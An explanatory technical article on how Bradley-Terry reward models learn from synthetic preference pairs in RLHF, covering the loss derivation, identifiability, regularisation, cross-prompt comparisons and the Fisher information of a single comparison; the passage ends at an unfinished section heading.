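# What synthetic preference pairs can teach a Bradley-Terry reward model

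## The Bradley-Terry model and how preference pairs train a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, then optimise the language model against the scores. In the last step, the reward model fills the role of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, but its scoring rule has to be learned from data first, whereas a game has fixed rules for awarding points.

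Reward models are commonly trained on comparisons rather than ratings that give each response a number, partly because relative judgements are often easier to get than calibrated scores, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels are relative, and Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, if the label is good. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a well-known human-labelled dataset, annotators compared an assistant's replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. The experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) use all 160,800 of its training pairs and all 8,552 of its test pairs.

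### Why pairs are often generated, and how

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while the same judgement from a frontier language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, labels for a training set as large as HH-RLHF would cost at least $160,000 from people and under $1,700 from a model. Buying human data also requires contracts, detailed instructions and weeks of deliveries, so many teams new to RLHF skip it. Practitioners also use synthetic data because they want pairs whose responses come from the current family of models, and a pipeline can sample new ones for each new checkpoint, though Lambert calls this motive poorly documented.

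A synthetic pair is a preference pair whose responses, label, or both came from a model or a rule rather than a person. Taken literally, this includes the pairs in HH-RLHF, where people chose between a model's replies. The interesting cases are those where the procedure also determines, or helps determine, which two responses are compared and which is preferred. These procedures fall into two families.

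One family of methods builds pairs by ranking samples. For example, a pipeline might draw N = 4 answers from one language model to a prompt asking why tides occur. A human or machine judge picks the best, which becomes the chosen response. Pukdee and colleagues describe two common ways to select the rejected response. Best-vs-Random takes any of the remaining three answers with equal probability. Best-vs-Worst takes the worst of the four, which may require a second judgement. With N = 2, both reduce to an ordinary comparison between two answers. The builders of the UltraFeedback preference dataset used ratings in a similar way, pairing the top-rated response with a randomly picked lower-rated one.

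The other family alters responses. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) presents Crome, a method in which a language model first lists the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality. A language model then rewrites an existing answer to worsen or improve one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Given a correct answer about tides, it might replace the Moon's gravity with a false cause. The original becomes the chosen response and the worsened copy the rejected one. If the rewrite improves the answer, the labels are reversed.

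A pipeline can also create a preference pair by changing the prompt and having the model write both responses. In Lambert's example, the pipeline asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the letter rule. It stores both poems as responses to the first prompt and marks the one written under the rule as chosen. Nobody has to rank the poems, because the prompt used to generate each one determines its label.

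### The model

Labels are wins and losses, and a reward model has to output numbers, so one needs an assumption about how the numbers produce the wins. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual one. It gives every item i a positive strength p_i and sets

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four.

The formula is almost a century old. Ernst Zermelo devised it to rate chess players, and he called p_i *Spielstärke*, or playing strength. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) dates his paper to 1929, while *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is named after them. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, under which the odds between two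 options don't depend on what other options are available, so some authors write "Bradley-Terry-Luce". The Elo ratings used in chess today are closely related to the model.

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network whose output can be any real number. Writing p_i = exp(r_i) removes the restriction:

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j).

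The middle step divides top and bottom by exp(r_i), and sigmoid(z) is simply the name for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The two scores enter only through their difference, the score gap. Solving for the gap gives

log( P / (1 − P) ) = r_i − r_j.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win, so under Bradley-Terry the log-odds and the score gap are the same number. The item with three times the strength has a score higher by log 3, about 1.10, and sigmoid(1.10) is 0.75 again. (Adding ten to every score changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero.)

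A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible response, as a chess federation does for every player, so it computes scores with a function r(x, y) of the prompt x and the response y. This function is usually a language model with a small linear layer on its final hidden state, the vector that represents the text the model has read. Fang and colleagues note that because all responses share this function, it gives predictions even for prompts and responses that never occurred in the data.

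### From the model to the training loss

Take one pair, with chosen response y_c and rejected response y_r. Under the current scores, the probability of the label that the dataset contains is sigmoid(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)). Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the whole set of labels as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms, and its logarithm is their sum. Flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, and each pair then contributes

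loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Some papers write the same quantity as log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Training minimises its average over the dataset. The logarithm has to come before the averaging because, as Lambert warns, maximising the average probability of the labels is a different problem.

The Bradley-Terry model is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. For a fixed list of items, the features for a comparison of i with j are a vector with +1 in place i, −1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. With the scores as weights, the weighted sum is r_i − r_j, and its sigmoid is the predicted probability that i wins. A reward model has the same structure but different features. If its last layer computes w·h(x, y), where h is the hidden state and w is a vector of weights, then the reward gap between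 the chosen and rejected responses is w·(h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)). The last layer therefore performs logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, and any constant term in that layer cancels. Every outcome is a "yes" because the chosen response always comes first, but this doesn't affect the fit, since swapping the two responses flips both the label and the sign of the features.

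Some numbers give a feel for the scale.

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Loss if the label were reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 3.049 |

When the gap between the two scores is zero, the reward model gives each response a probability of one half, and the loss is log 2. If the model ranks the pair correctly with a gap of 3, the loss is already close to zero. The last two columns differ by exactly the gap, so when the model confidently ranks a pair the wrong way, the loss is roughly equal to the gap.

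The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − P), where P is the probability in the second column. Its size is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.27 at 1 and 0.05 at 3. Each training step therefore raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, by a lot when the reward model gave the label a low probability and by very little when it gave the label a probability near 1. If every response had a score that could be adjusted independently, these changes would cancel out when each response's expected number of wins equalled its actual number. Hamilton and colleagues call this condition the retrodictive criterion. They also derive Bradley-Terry from it, by finding the win probabilities that satisfy it with the greatest entropy, which roughly means with the fewest further assumptions.

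### What the model assumes

The derivation makes several assumptions that later sections test. It assumes that each response has a single score for its prompt, regardless of who judges it or which response it is compared with. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and each pair could in principle have its own win probability, but the Bradley-Terry model computes all 45 probabilities from nine independent score differences.

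The probability also depends only on the gap between the two scores. Two excellent answers with scores 9 and 8 give the same 0.731 as two poor ones with scores 2 and 1. For a given gap, the probability is the same whether the two texts differ in a single word or have nothing in common.

Multiplying the probabilities of the labels to get the likelihood assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that once the scores are known, one label carries no information about another. Fang and colleagues add that the usual statistical analysis also implicitly assumes that the choice of which items to compare is unrelated to their strengths. This second assumption matters more for synthetic pairs than for a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone, because a pipeline that picks the best and worst of N samples chooses its pairs by strength.

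### Chains of comparisons

Since log-odds are differences of scores, they add along a chain:

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) = r_A − r_C.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8. Each of these means odds of 4 to 1. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds, so even without a direct comparison of A and C, the model puts the odds of A beating C at 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 0.94.

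I. J. Good proposed in 1955 that odds should multiply in this way, and Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from that requirement. They also describe a justification that Thomas Jech gave in 1983 for the case where A and C can meet only through B. A is counted as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, C is counted as the winner if both results go the other way, and any other outcome is left undecided. With the numbers above, A wins with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and C with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a ratio of 16 to 1. Jech thought this was the one correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues reasonably find that "a little bold", since Jech's argument covers how to score an indirect comparison, and a direct meeting between A and C could still turn out differently.

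Two weaker conditions will be useful when the exact rule fails. Both assume that A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time.

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires that A then beats C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires that A then beats C at least as often as the larger of the two rates in the premise.

Bradley-Terry satisfies the strong condition. If both rates are at least one half, both gaps are zero or positive, so the gap between A and C, which is their sum, is at least as large as either. Since the sigmoid rises with the gap, the probability for A against C is at least as large as the other two. The strong condition implies the weak one, but neither implies Bradley-Terry. In the example, weak transitivity allows any value from 0.5 upwards for A against C, strong transitivity allows any value from 0.8 upwards, and Bradley-Terry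 allows only 16/17. A rock-paper-scissors cycle, where each option usually beats the next, violates even the weak condition.

### Thurstone's model and random utility

The main alternative to Bradley-Terry dates from 1927 and is due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. In his model, a judge perceives each item's true strength plus a normally distributed error and prefers whichever item looks stronger, so the normal distribution function replaces the sigmoid. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds. If A beats B with probability 0.8 and B beats C with probability 0.8, then A beats C with probability of about 0.954, compared with 0.941 under Bradley-Terry. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

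Bradley-Terry can also be read as a random-utility model, in which a chooser takes the option with the highest utility and each option's utility is a fixed score plus noise. Suppose the noise terms are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random quantities. Then the probability that i beats j is exactly sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where the scale of the noise sets the unit of the scores. On this account, a judge who responds to the strongest of many small impressions is closer to Bradley and Terry's model than to Thurstone's, which better matches a judge who responds to their average.

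## What a set of comparisons can determine about the reward

Training uses the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse, to infer scores from labels. Different sets of scores can imply exactly the same probabilities, and then collecting more labels on the same pairs won't help us tell which set is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its value.

### A free constant for every prompt

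Comparisons can never identify the overall level of the scores, because the scores have no natural zero. This is harmless in a chess league. Fang and colleagues list the usual conventions for fixing the level, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one player's score to zero.

Preference data for reward models leave a separate constant free for each prompt, because the two responses in a pair nearly always answer the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of reward model ensembles, points out that adding any function of the prompt alone, C(x), to the reward r(x, y) leaves the loss unchanged, because C(x) cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Suppose a model scores two answers about tides at 2 and 1, and two goldfish poems at 7 and 5. Subtracting 10 from both poems' scores fits the data equally well but ranks both poems below both answers.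 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proves the same invariance. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, rather than treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

The constants cause problems when someone combines several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores as a cautious estimate. If one of two models scores all responses about tides five points lower than the other does, the minimum is nearly always that model's score, and the other model has almost no effect. *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a small multiple of (r_chosen + r_rejected)² to the loss, which pushes the two scores in a pair towards opposite values such as 0.5 and −0.5. This sets the constants by convention, so a prompt with two excellent responses and a prompt with two dreadful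 ones both end up with an average score near zero.

### Scale and sharpness

Judges differ in how reliably they notice a given difference in quality. One can write this as

P(i beats j) = sigmoid(β(r_i − r_j)),

where β is the judge's sharpness. At β = 0 the judge tosses a coin, and as β grows the judge picks the higher-scoring response almost every time. A gap of 1 with β = 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and so does a gap of 2 with β = 1. Only the product matters, so a large fitted gap can come from responses that differ a lot or from a judge who rarely misses a small difference.

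The standard loss sets β to 1, which measures the reward in units of the judge's noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a more flexible model in which each response has its own mean reward and standard deviation. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale. To set it, the paper proposes a different kind of label, the probability that a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.84 of exceeding 0 and 0.5 of exceeding 1. The 0.5 puts the mean at 1, and the 0.84 puts 0 one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is also 1.

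### Unconnected comparisons

The comparison graph has a node for each response and an edge between any two that a judge compared. If the graph has separate pieces, each piece has its own free constant, so comparisons among n responses in c pieces determine n − c independent reward gaps. Each prompt has its own free constant because pairs within a prompt never link its responses to another prompt's.

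Most datasets are far more fragmented than that. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. The graph is then N/2 disconnected edges. They contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. A graph of randomly chosen pairs needs about (N log N)/2 comparisons before it is likely to be connected. For 10,000 responses that is about 46,000, but a dataset that uses each response once has only 5,000.

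The comparisons must connect the items, but that alone doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the reward gap between two of them. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives an error bound for a fitted gap that depends partly on the electrical resistance between the two items, treating each comparison as a resistor. A single long chain of comparisons has high resistance, so it gives a poor estimate.

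### When the best fit is infinite

Even a connected graph doesn't guarantee finite scores. Ford showed in 1957 that the scores are finite exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this using a graph with an arrow from i to j whenever i has beaten j at least once. The best fit is finite, and unique once a convention fixes the constant, exactly when one can follow the arrows from any item to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) adds that one can check the condition only after seeing the outcomes, so a good choice of pairs makes a finite fit likely but doesn't guarantee it.

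Suppose A beats B in 3 comparisons out of 4, and B beats C in 3 out of 4. Ford's condition holds, since B beats A once and C beats B once. The best fit reproduces both rates, so the reward gap in each pair is log 3, or about 1.10. The gap between A and C is therefore log 9, and the model predicts that A beats C nine times in ten, although nobody compared them.

Suppose instead that A beats B in all four comparisons. Neither B nor C has beaten A, so the condition fails. The four comparisons contribute 4·log(1 + exp(−g)) to the loss, where g is the gap between A and B. This is 0.027 at g = 5 and 0.0002 at g = 10, and it keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimises the loss. Butler and Whelan use graph theory to analyse such data in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The fitted probabilities still have limits, which here are 1 for A over B, 1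 for A over C and 3/4 for B over C. But an infinite gap is hardly a credible estimate of quality. If A's true rate against B were 3/4, A would still win all four comparisons about 32% of the time.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise reveal how far apart two rewards are, because the judge makes more mistakes on close pairs. Noiseless comparisons reveal only which reward is higher. A synthetic pipeline that marks every corrupted copy as rejected produces labels that never vary, so they give no information about the size of the difference.

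A dataset with a single label per pair can still determine a finite reward gap. If a noisy judge prefers the more polite response in 70 of 100 similar pairs, a reward model that assigns the same gap to every pair will fit a gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. If a rule labels the more polite response as better in all 100, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so something other than the labels has to limit the gap.

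One candidate is a ridge penalty, which adds (λ/2)g² to the loss. Fang and colleagues note that this kind of regularisation ensures a unique finite solution for any set of outcomes, and that a Bayesian prior has much the same effect. The table gives the best gap for one kind of pair whose label never varies, assuming the model can set this gap independently of the others.

| Penalty λ | Fitted gap from 1 pair | Fitted gap from 10 pairs |
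|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The labels in every cell are unanimous, so the size of the reward gap depends on the penalty and the number of pairs. If a pipeline generates ten times as many factual corruptions as stylistic ones, the penalised model will tend to put a larger gap on factual errors, even though the labels are no evidence that factual errors are worse.

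Early stopping has a similar effect. A gap that starts at zero and is raised directly by small gradient steps grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3. The training schedule then determines whether the model assigns a probability of 90% or 99% to a label that is certain.

### How shared features help

If every response had its own free score, a dataset of pairs with no responses in common would determine almost nothing beyond those pairs. Reward models avoid this by computing scores from features that many responses share. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w, the log-odds that the first response in a pair is preferred are w·d, where d is its feature vector minus the second's. Two weight vectors w and w′ give the same probabilities on every pair exactly when (w − w′)·d = 0 for every d in the data. So the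 weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences span the whole feature space. Pairs with no response in common can therefore help determine the same weights, and with D features, as few as D kinds of pair can be enough.

The condition is easy to violate. Suppose the reward depends on length, in hundreds of words, and on the number of correct facts, and that in every pair the longer response has one extra fact per extra hundred words. All the differences then point along (1, 1), so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit equally well, but adding a hundred words of padding raises the score by 2 under the first, by 1 under the second and not at all under the third. A ridge penalty would select (1, 1), which has the smallest squared size, and so would give length half the total weight. Adding pairs that differ only in length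 would separate the two weights, which more pairs of the original kind could not do.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing for a method that infers how much a user cares about each of several known rewards. Comparisons give no direct information about directions outside the span of the observed differences, and a prior has to fill those in. One of the paper's tasks, summarising radiology reports, uses 29 rewards, so ten comparisons leave at least 19 directions to the prior.

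Features help only if they replace the individual scores. In *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, Yan (2025) analyses a model that gives every item a free score and also includes features. The weights on an item's own fixed features are not identifiable in this model, because the free scores can absorb any effect those features have. The weights on features of the match itself, such as home advantage in sport, can still be identifiable. The equivalent for a judge of text is which response came first.

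Sharing features across prompts also affects the free constants. A feature that depends only on the prompt cancels in every reward difference, so its weight stays free. Other features make rewards comparable across prompts. If a correct fact is worth one point, an answer with five facts outscores a poem with two, other things being equal. But this ranking assumes that a fact is worth the same for every prompt, and no comparison in the data has tested that assumption.

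### Convergence for neural reward models

Sun and colleagues extend the argument to rewards that aren't linear. They assume each prompt and response has a known embedding, a vector computed by a language model, and that the true reward is an unknown smooth function of that vector. They train a multilayer network with the Bradley-Terry loss to estimate this function. They prove that as the number of pairs grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones, provided training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. The estimated reward gaps between responses then also approach the true gaps in a large part of the embedding space.

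Converting a predicted probability into a reward gap divides the error by p(1 − p), where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. The divisor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same error in probability produces an error in the gap about 25 times as large at p = 0.99. This is a reason for annotators to compare responses fairly close in reward.

It's a useful result in principle, but it gives little assurance about a synthetic dataset. The theorem averages the error over the kind of pairs in the training data, so training within prompts gives no guarantee about gaps between prompts. It also assumes a bounded true reward, which excludes labels that are certain. And the rate is extremely slow when the embedding is large. The main factor in the bound shrinks as

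n^(−(1 + a)k / ((1 + a)k + d)),

where k measures how smooth the reward is and a measures how rarely the data contain very lopsided pairs. With k = 2, a = 1 and d = 1,000, the exponent is about −0.004, and halving this factor would take more than 10^75 times as many pairs. Reward models plainly learn from far fewer, presumably because the reward is much simpler in terms of a good embedding than the theorem assumes.

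### Whether the order is enough

Suppose a pipeline samples 500 responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same response. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model needs only order consistency, meaning that it ranks responses as the true reward does, and does not need accurate Bradley-Terry probabilities.

They also prove that a model that matches noisy labels often enough will match the true order, but the bound is loose. For a model that matches 99% of the labels, it guarantees at most 60% agreement with the true order, and only if the judge is right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. In their default simulations, the judge got 28–30% of labels wrong. The case for order consistency therefore rests mainly on the simple argument about picking the top response and their experiments.

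If only the order of the responses matters, simpler training methods also work. For example, an ordinary classifier can be trained on single responses to predict whether each was chosen or rejected in its pair, with its log-odds used as the score. This score estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it tends to meet. When all responses face the same mix of opponents, better responses win more often, so the scores preserve the order.

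Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model, the "golden model", stood in for the human judge. It labelled each pair correctly with probability sigmoid(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between its scores for the two responses. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 cut the share of wrong labels from about 38% to 5%. In testing, the golden model's noiseless scores served as the truth, and the researchers measured how much the golden score improved when the trained model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models at each training set size, from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance declined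 less as errors increased.

The simulated judge followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a wrong model of the judge can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. However, the test didn't score the accuracy of the reward gaps, and each method ran with only one untuned configuration.

The gaps between rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one leads with equal chance to a win or to a loss of 10. If the win is worth 5, the risky action averages −2.5 and the safe one is better. If the win is worth 20, the risky action averages 5 and is the better choice, even though the order of the three outcomes hasn't changed. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make the same distinction between deterministic and uncertain tasks, and add that gaps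 can also help a learner work out the order. Someone who strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B must prefer B to C, and a learner given those strengths can infer this without comparing B and C directly. So order is enough for choosing among finished responses, but a learner may still need gaps to get that order right.

### Comparisons across prompts

Comparing responses to different prompts would join the separate pieces of the comparison graph and fix the prompts' constants relative to one another. The Bradley-Terry formula allows such comparisons. Sun and colleagues recommend them for another reason: they make labels more reliable.

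When the true scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the share of random pairs labeled correctly depends on βσ, where β is the judge's sharpness. The share is 67.5% when βσ is 1 and 77.8% when βσ is 2, so doubling the spread of scores helps as much as doubling the judge's sharpness. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score. If the distributions share a symmetric, single-peaked shape and the judge's accuracy rises with the gap in score at a diminishing rate, random pairs across prompts provably get at least as many correct labels on average as random pairs within a prompt.

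A correct label isn't necessarily a useful one, however. If responses to one prompt score higher on the whole than responses to another, a judge will get many cross-prompt pairs right for a reason that has no bearing on which response to a given prompt is better. (How much a label teaches is the subject of the next section.)

The experiments are more persuasive because they tested choices within a prompt. With 40,000 pairs and β = 1, training on cross-prompt pairs beat training on same-prompt pairs for both datasets, all six language models and all three implementations of the reward model. To find out why, Sun and colleagues ranked ten responses per prompt by golden score and built two artificial datasets. When they paired the two middle responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When they paired the best response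 with the worst, cross-prompt pairs had a smaller advantage but did no evident harm. Randomly sampled same-prompt pairs had average score gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary sampling often yields responses too similar for a reward model to learn much from them.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested the idea again while studying how to choose which pairs to label. In each round, a selection rule picked a batch from up to 20,000 candidate pairs, the golden model labelled it, and they retrained the reward model. They ran eight selection rules with three language models, once with candidates from the same prompt and once from different prompts. They measured quality by the rank correlation with golden scores within each test prompt and by the golden score of the best of 500 responses. In most cases, the cross-prompt version needed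 fewer labels to reach a given quality. Every rule benefited, most of all the one that picks pairs the current model rates closest to 50-50, probably because near-ties within a prompt are often near-duplicates, while near-ties across prompts can have very different features.

In both sets of experiments the judge was a reward model, which scores any response and so can "compare" an explanation of tides with a poem. If this golden model was itself trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, the levels of its scores for different prompts are partly arbitrary, and so are the cross-prompt labels. The gains within prompts suggest that this did little harm, but they don't show that a person or a language model could make such comparisons consistently. Shen, Sun and Ton accept that the method needs one reward scale for all prompts. They find this plausible for prompts that differ by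 a word but mean the same thing, and they acknowledge that the reward may change so abruptly between other prompts that what the model learns from one doesn't apply to the next.

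## How much information one comparison carries

Each comparison produces one binary label, but some labels narrow down the reward far more than others. Under the Bradley-Terry model, we can estimate how informative a label will be before collecting it, which is useful when a pipeline can generate more pairs than it can label.

Take two responses with a score gap of g, so that the first wins with probability p = sigmoid(g). Let y be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is y·g − log(1 + exp(g)), and its slope with respect to g is y − p. A steep slope means that a small change in g would make the observed label noticeably more or less probable. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope, which here is the variance of a coin that lands heads with probability p:

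I(g) = average of (y − p)² = p(1 − p).

Information from independent labels adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimate. After n labels on the same pair, the estimated gap therefore has a variance of about 1 / (n·p(1 − p)). The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error to 0.2.

| Win probability p | Score gap | Information p(1 − p) | Labels worth one label at p = 0.5 | Labels for a standard error of 0.2 |
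|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 156 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 278 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 25 | 2,525 |

At p = 0.99, about 99 of every 100 labels go the expected way, and each has a slope of only 0.01. The remaining label goes the other way, has a slope of −0.99, and accounts for 99% of the information. The size of the gap remains very uncertain until some of these reversals appear. A gap of 3.5 would produce 100 unanimous labels about 5% of the time, and any larger gap would produce them more often.

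### Sharp and blunt judges

Discriminability, or how reliably a judge tells two responses apart, depends on the product of the gap and the judge's sharpness β. With p = sigmoid(βg), the slope of the log-likelihood becomes β(y − p), and the information about the gap becomes

I(g) = β²p(1 − p).

When two responses are nearly tied, each label from a judge with half the sharpness carries a quarter of the information, so reaching the same precision takes four times as many labels.

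In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) applies this formula to judges with limited attention. He models the log-odds of a label as η + βΔ, where Δ is the gap the judge would find after full deliberation, β measures how much attention the judge gives that pair, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first response. Labels can then split evenly either because the two responses are about equally good or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice.

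Suppose a fluent explanation of tides contains a well-hidden false cause. The true gap Δ between it and the correct version is 3, but β is 0.1 for this pair, so the correct version wins 57% of the time. Each label carries about 0.0024 units of information about the gap. That is roughly a hundredth of what a label from an attentive judge with β = 1 would carry on a near-tie. More such labels would sharpen the estimate of βΔ but could not separate β from Δ.

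Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to find out which response is better. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels that any method needs to tell a gap of +δ from a gap of −δ. For δ = 1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 4 labels when β = 1 and 325 when β = 0.1. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels in the first case and about 1,080 in the second.

Xing's reanalysis of a perception experiment shows how much sharpness can vary between people. In the experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap, which ran in whole steps from −3 to 3. The participants' fitted sharpness ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Under the formula, a label from the sharpest participant on a near-tie carries 36 times as much information about the size of the gap as one from the least sharp. At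 a gap of 1, the ratio falls to about 9. At a gap of 3, the least sharp participant's label carries about 15 times as much information as the sharpest's, because the sharpest participant almost never makes a mistake on such a pair.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove a general version of this result, that the judge with the highest sharpness isn't necessarily the most informative. They take it as a reason to have people from other fields, and not only lawyers and judges, compare answers to legal questions. This goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because every judge in their model responds to the same reward. A layperson therefore adds no separate perspective, and helps only by making more mistakes, which makes large gaps easier to measure. Giving the lawyers closer pairs is an alternative to adding laypeople.

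### From gaps to feature weights

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so the gap between two particular responses is usually of little interest in itself. What matters is what the label reveals about the model's weights. For a linear reward with weights w and feature difference d, the gap is w·d. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is (y − p)d, and the information becomes a matrix,

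I(w) = p(1 − p) d dᵀ,

where d dᵀ is the square table of products of the entries of d. With a single feature it reduces to d²p(1 − p). The next table uses one feature with a true weight of 1, so the gap equals the feature difference.

| Feature difference d | Win probability | Information about the gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
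| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.089 |

A comparison gives the most information about the gap when each response is equally likely to win, but it gives the most information about the weight when the gap is about 2.4 and the better response wins about 92% of the time. Dividing the estimated gap by d gives an estimate of the weight, and it divides the error by d too. Making the responses more different therefore improves the estimate of the weight at first, even though the gap becomes harder to measure. The improvement stops where wd·tanh(wd/2) = 2, which gives the gap of 2.4.

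The best win probability is the same for any nonzero weight, but the best feature difference is 2.4/w, and nobody knows w in advance. If someone chooses d = 2.4 because they expect a weight of 1, but the true weight is 2.5, the reward gap is 6 and the pair gives only a fifth of the information that the best pair would have given. Methods for choosing pairs usually handle this by alternating between estimating the weights and choosing pairs.

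If the judge has a known sharpness β, a comparison with feature difference d carries information (βd)²p(1 − p) about the weight w, where p = sigmoid(βwd). Since β and d appear only as a product, the maximum over d is 0.439/w² for every judge. A less sharp judge can therefore be as useful as a sharper one if the pipeline can find pairs with proportionally larger feature differences. Sharpness matters when the pipeline can't find such pairs, which is often the case because samples from one model for one prompt tend to be similar.

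The first row of the table describes a pair of identical responses. Either response is equally likely to be preferred, so p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25. This value measures how much information the label carries about the gap, but the gap between identical responses is already known to be zero under every possible weight. The label therefore provides no information about the weight.

Some pairs with evenly split labels are informative, however. In the earlier example of length and correct facts, suppose the true weights are 0 for length and 1 for facts. If two answers contain the same facts but one is padded with a hundred extra words, the labels also split evenly, which shows that padding does not raise the reward. Here d = (1, 0), and each label contributes 0.25 to the information about the weight on length.

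One pair gives information only in the direction of d, so the information matrix has a positive determinant only if the pairs meet the spanning condition for identifiability. If every pair has d = (1, 1), the determinant is zero. One label on a (1, 1) pair and one on a padding pair are enough to raise it to about 0.05.

### What the learner already knows

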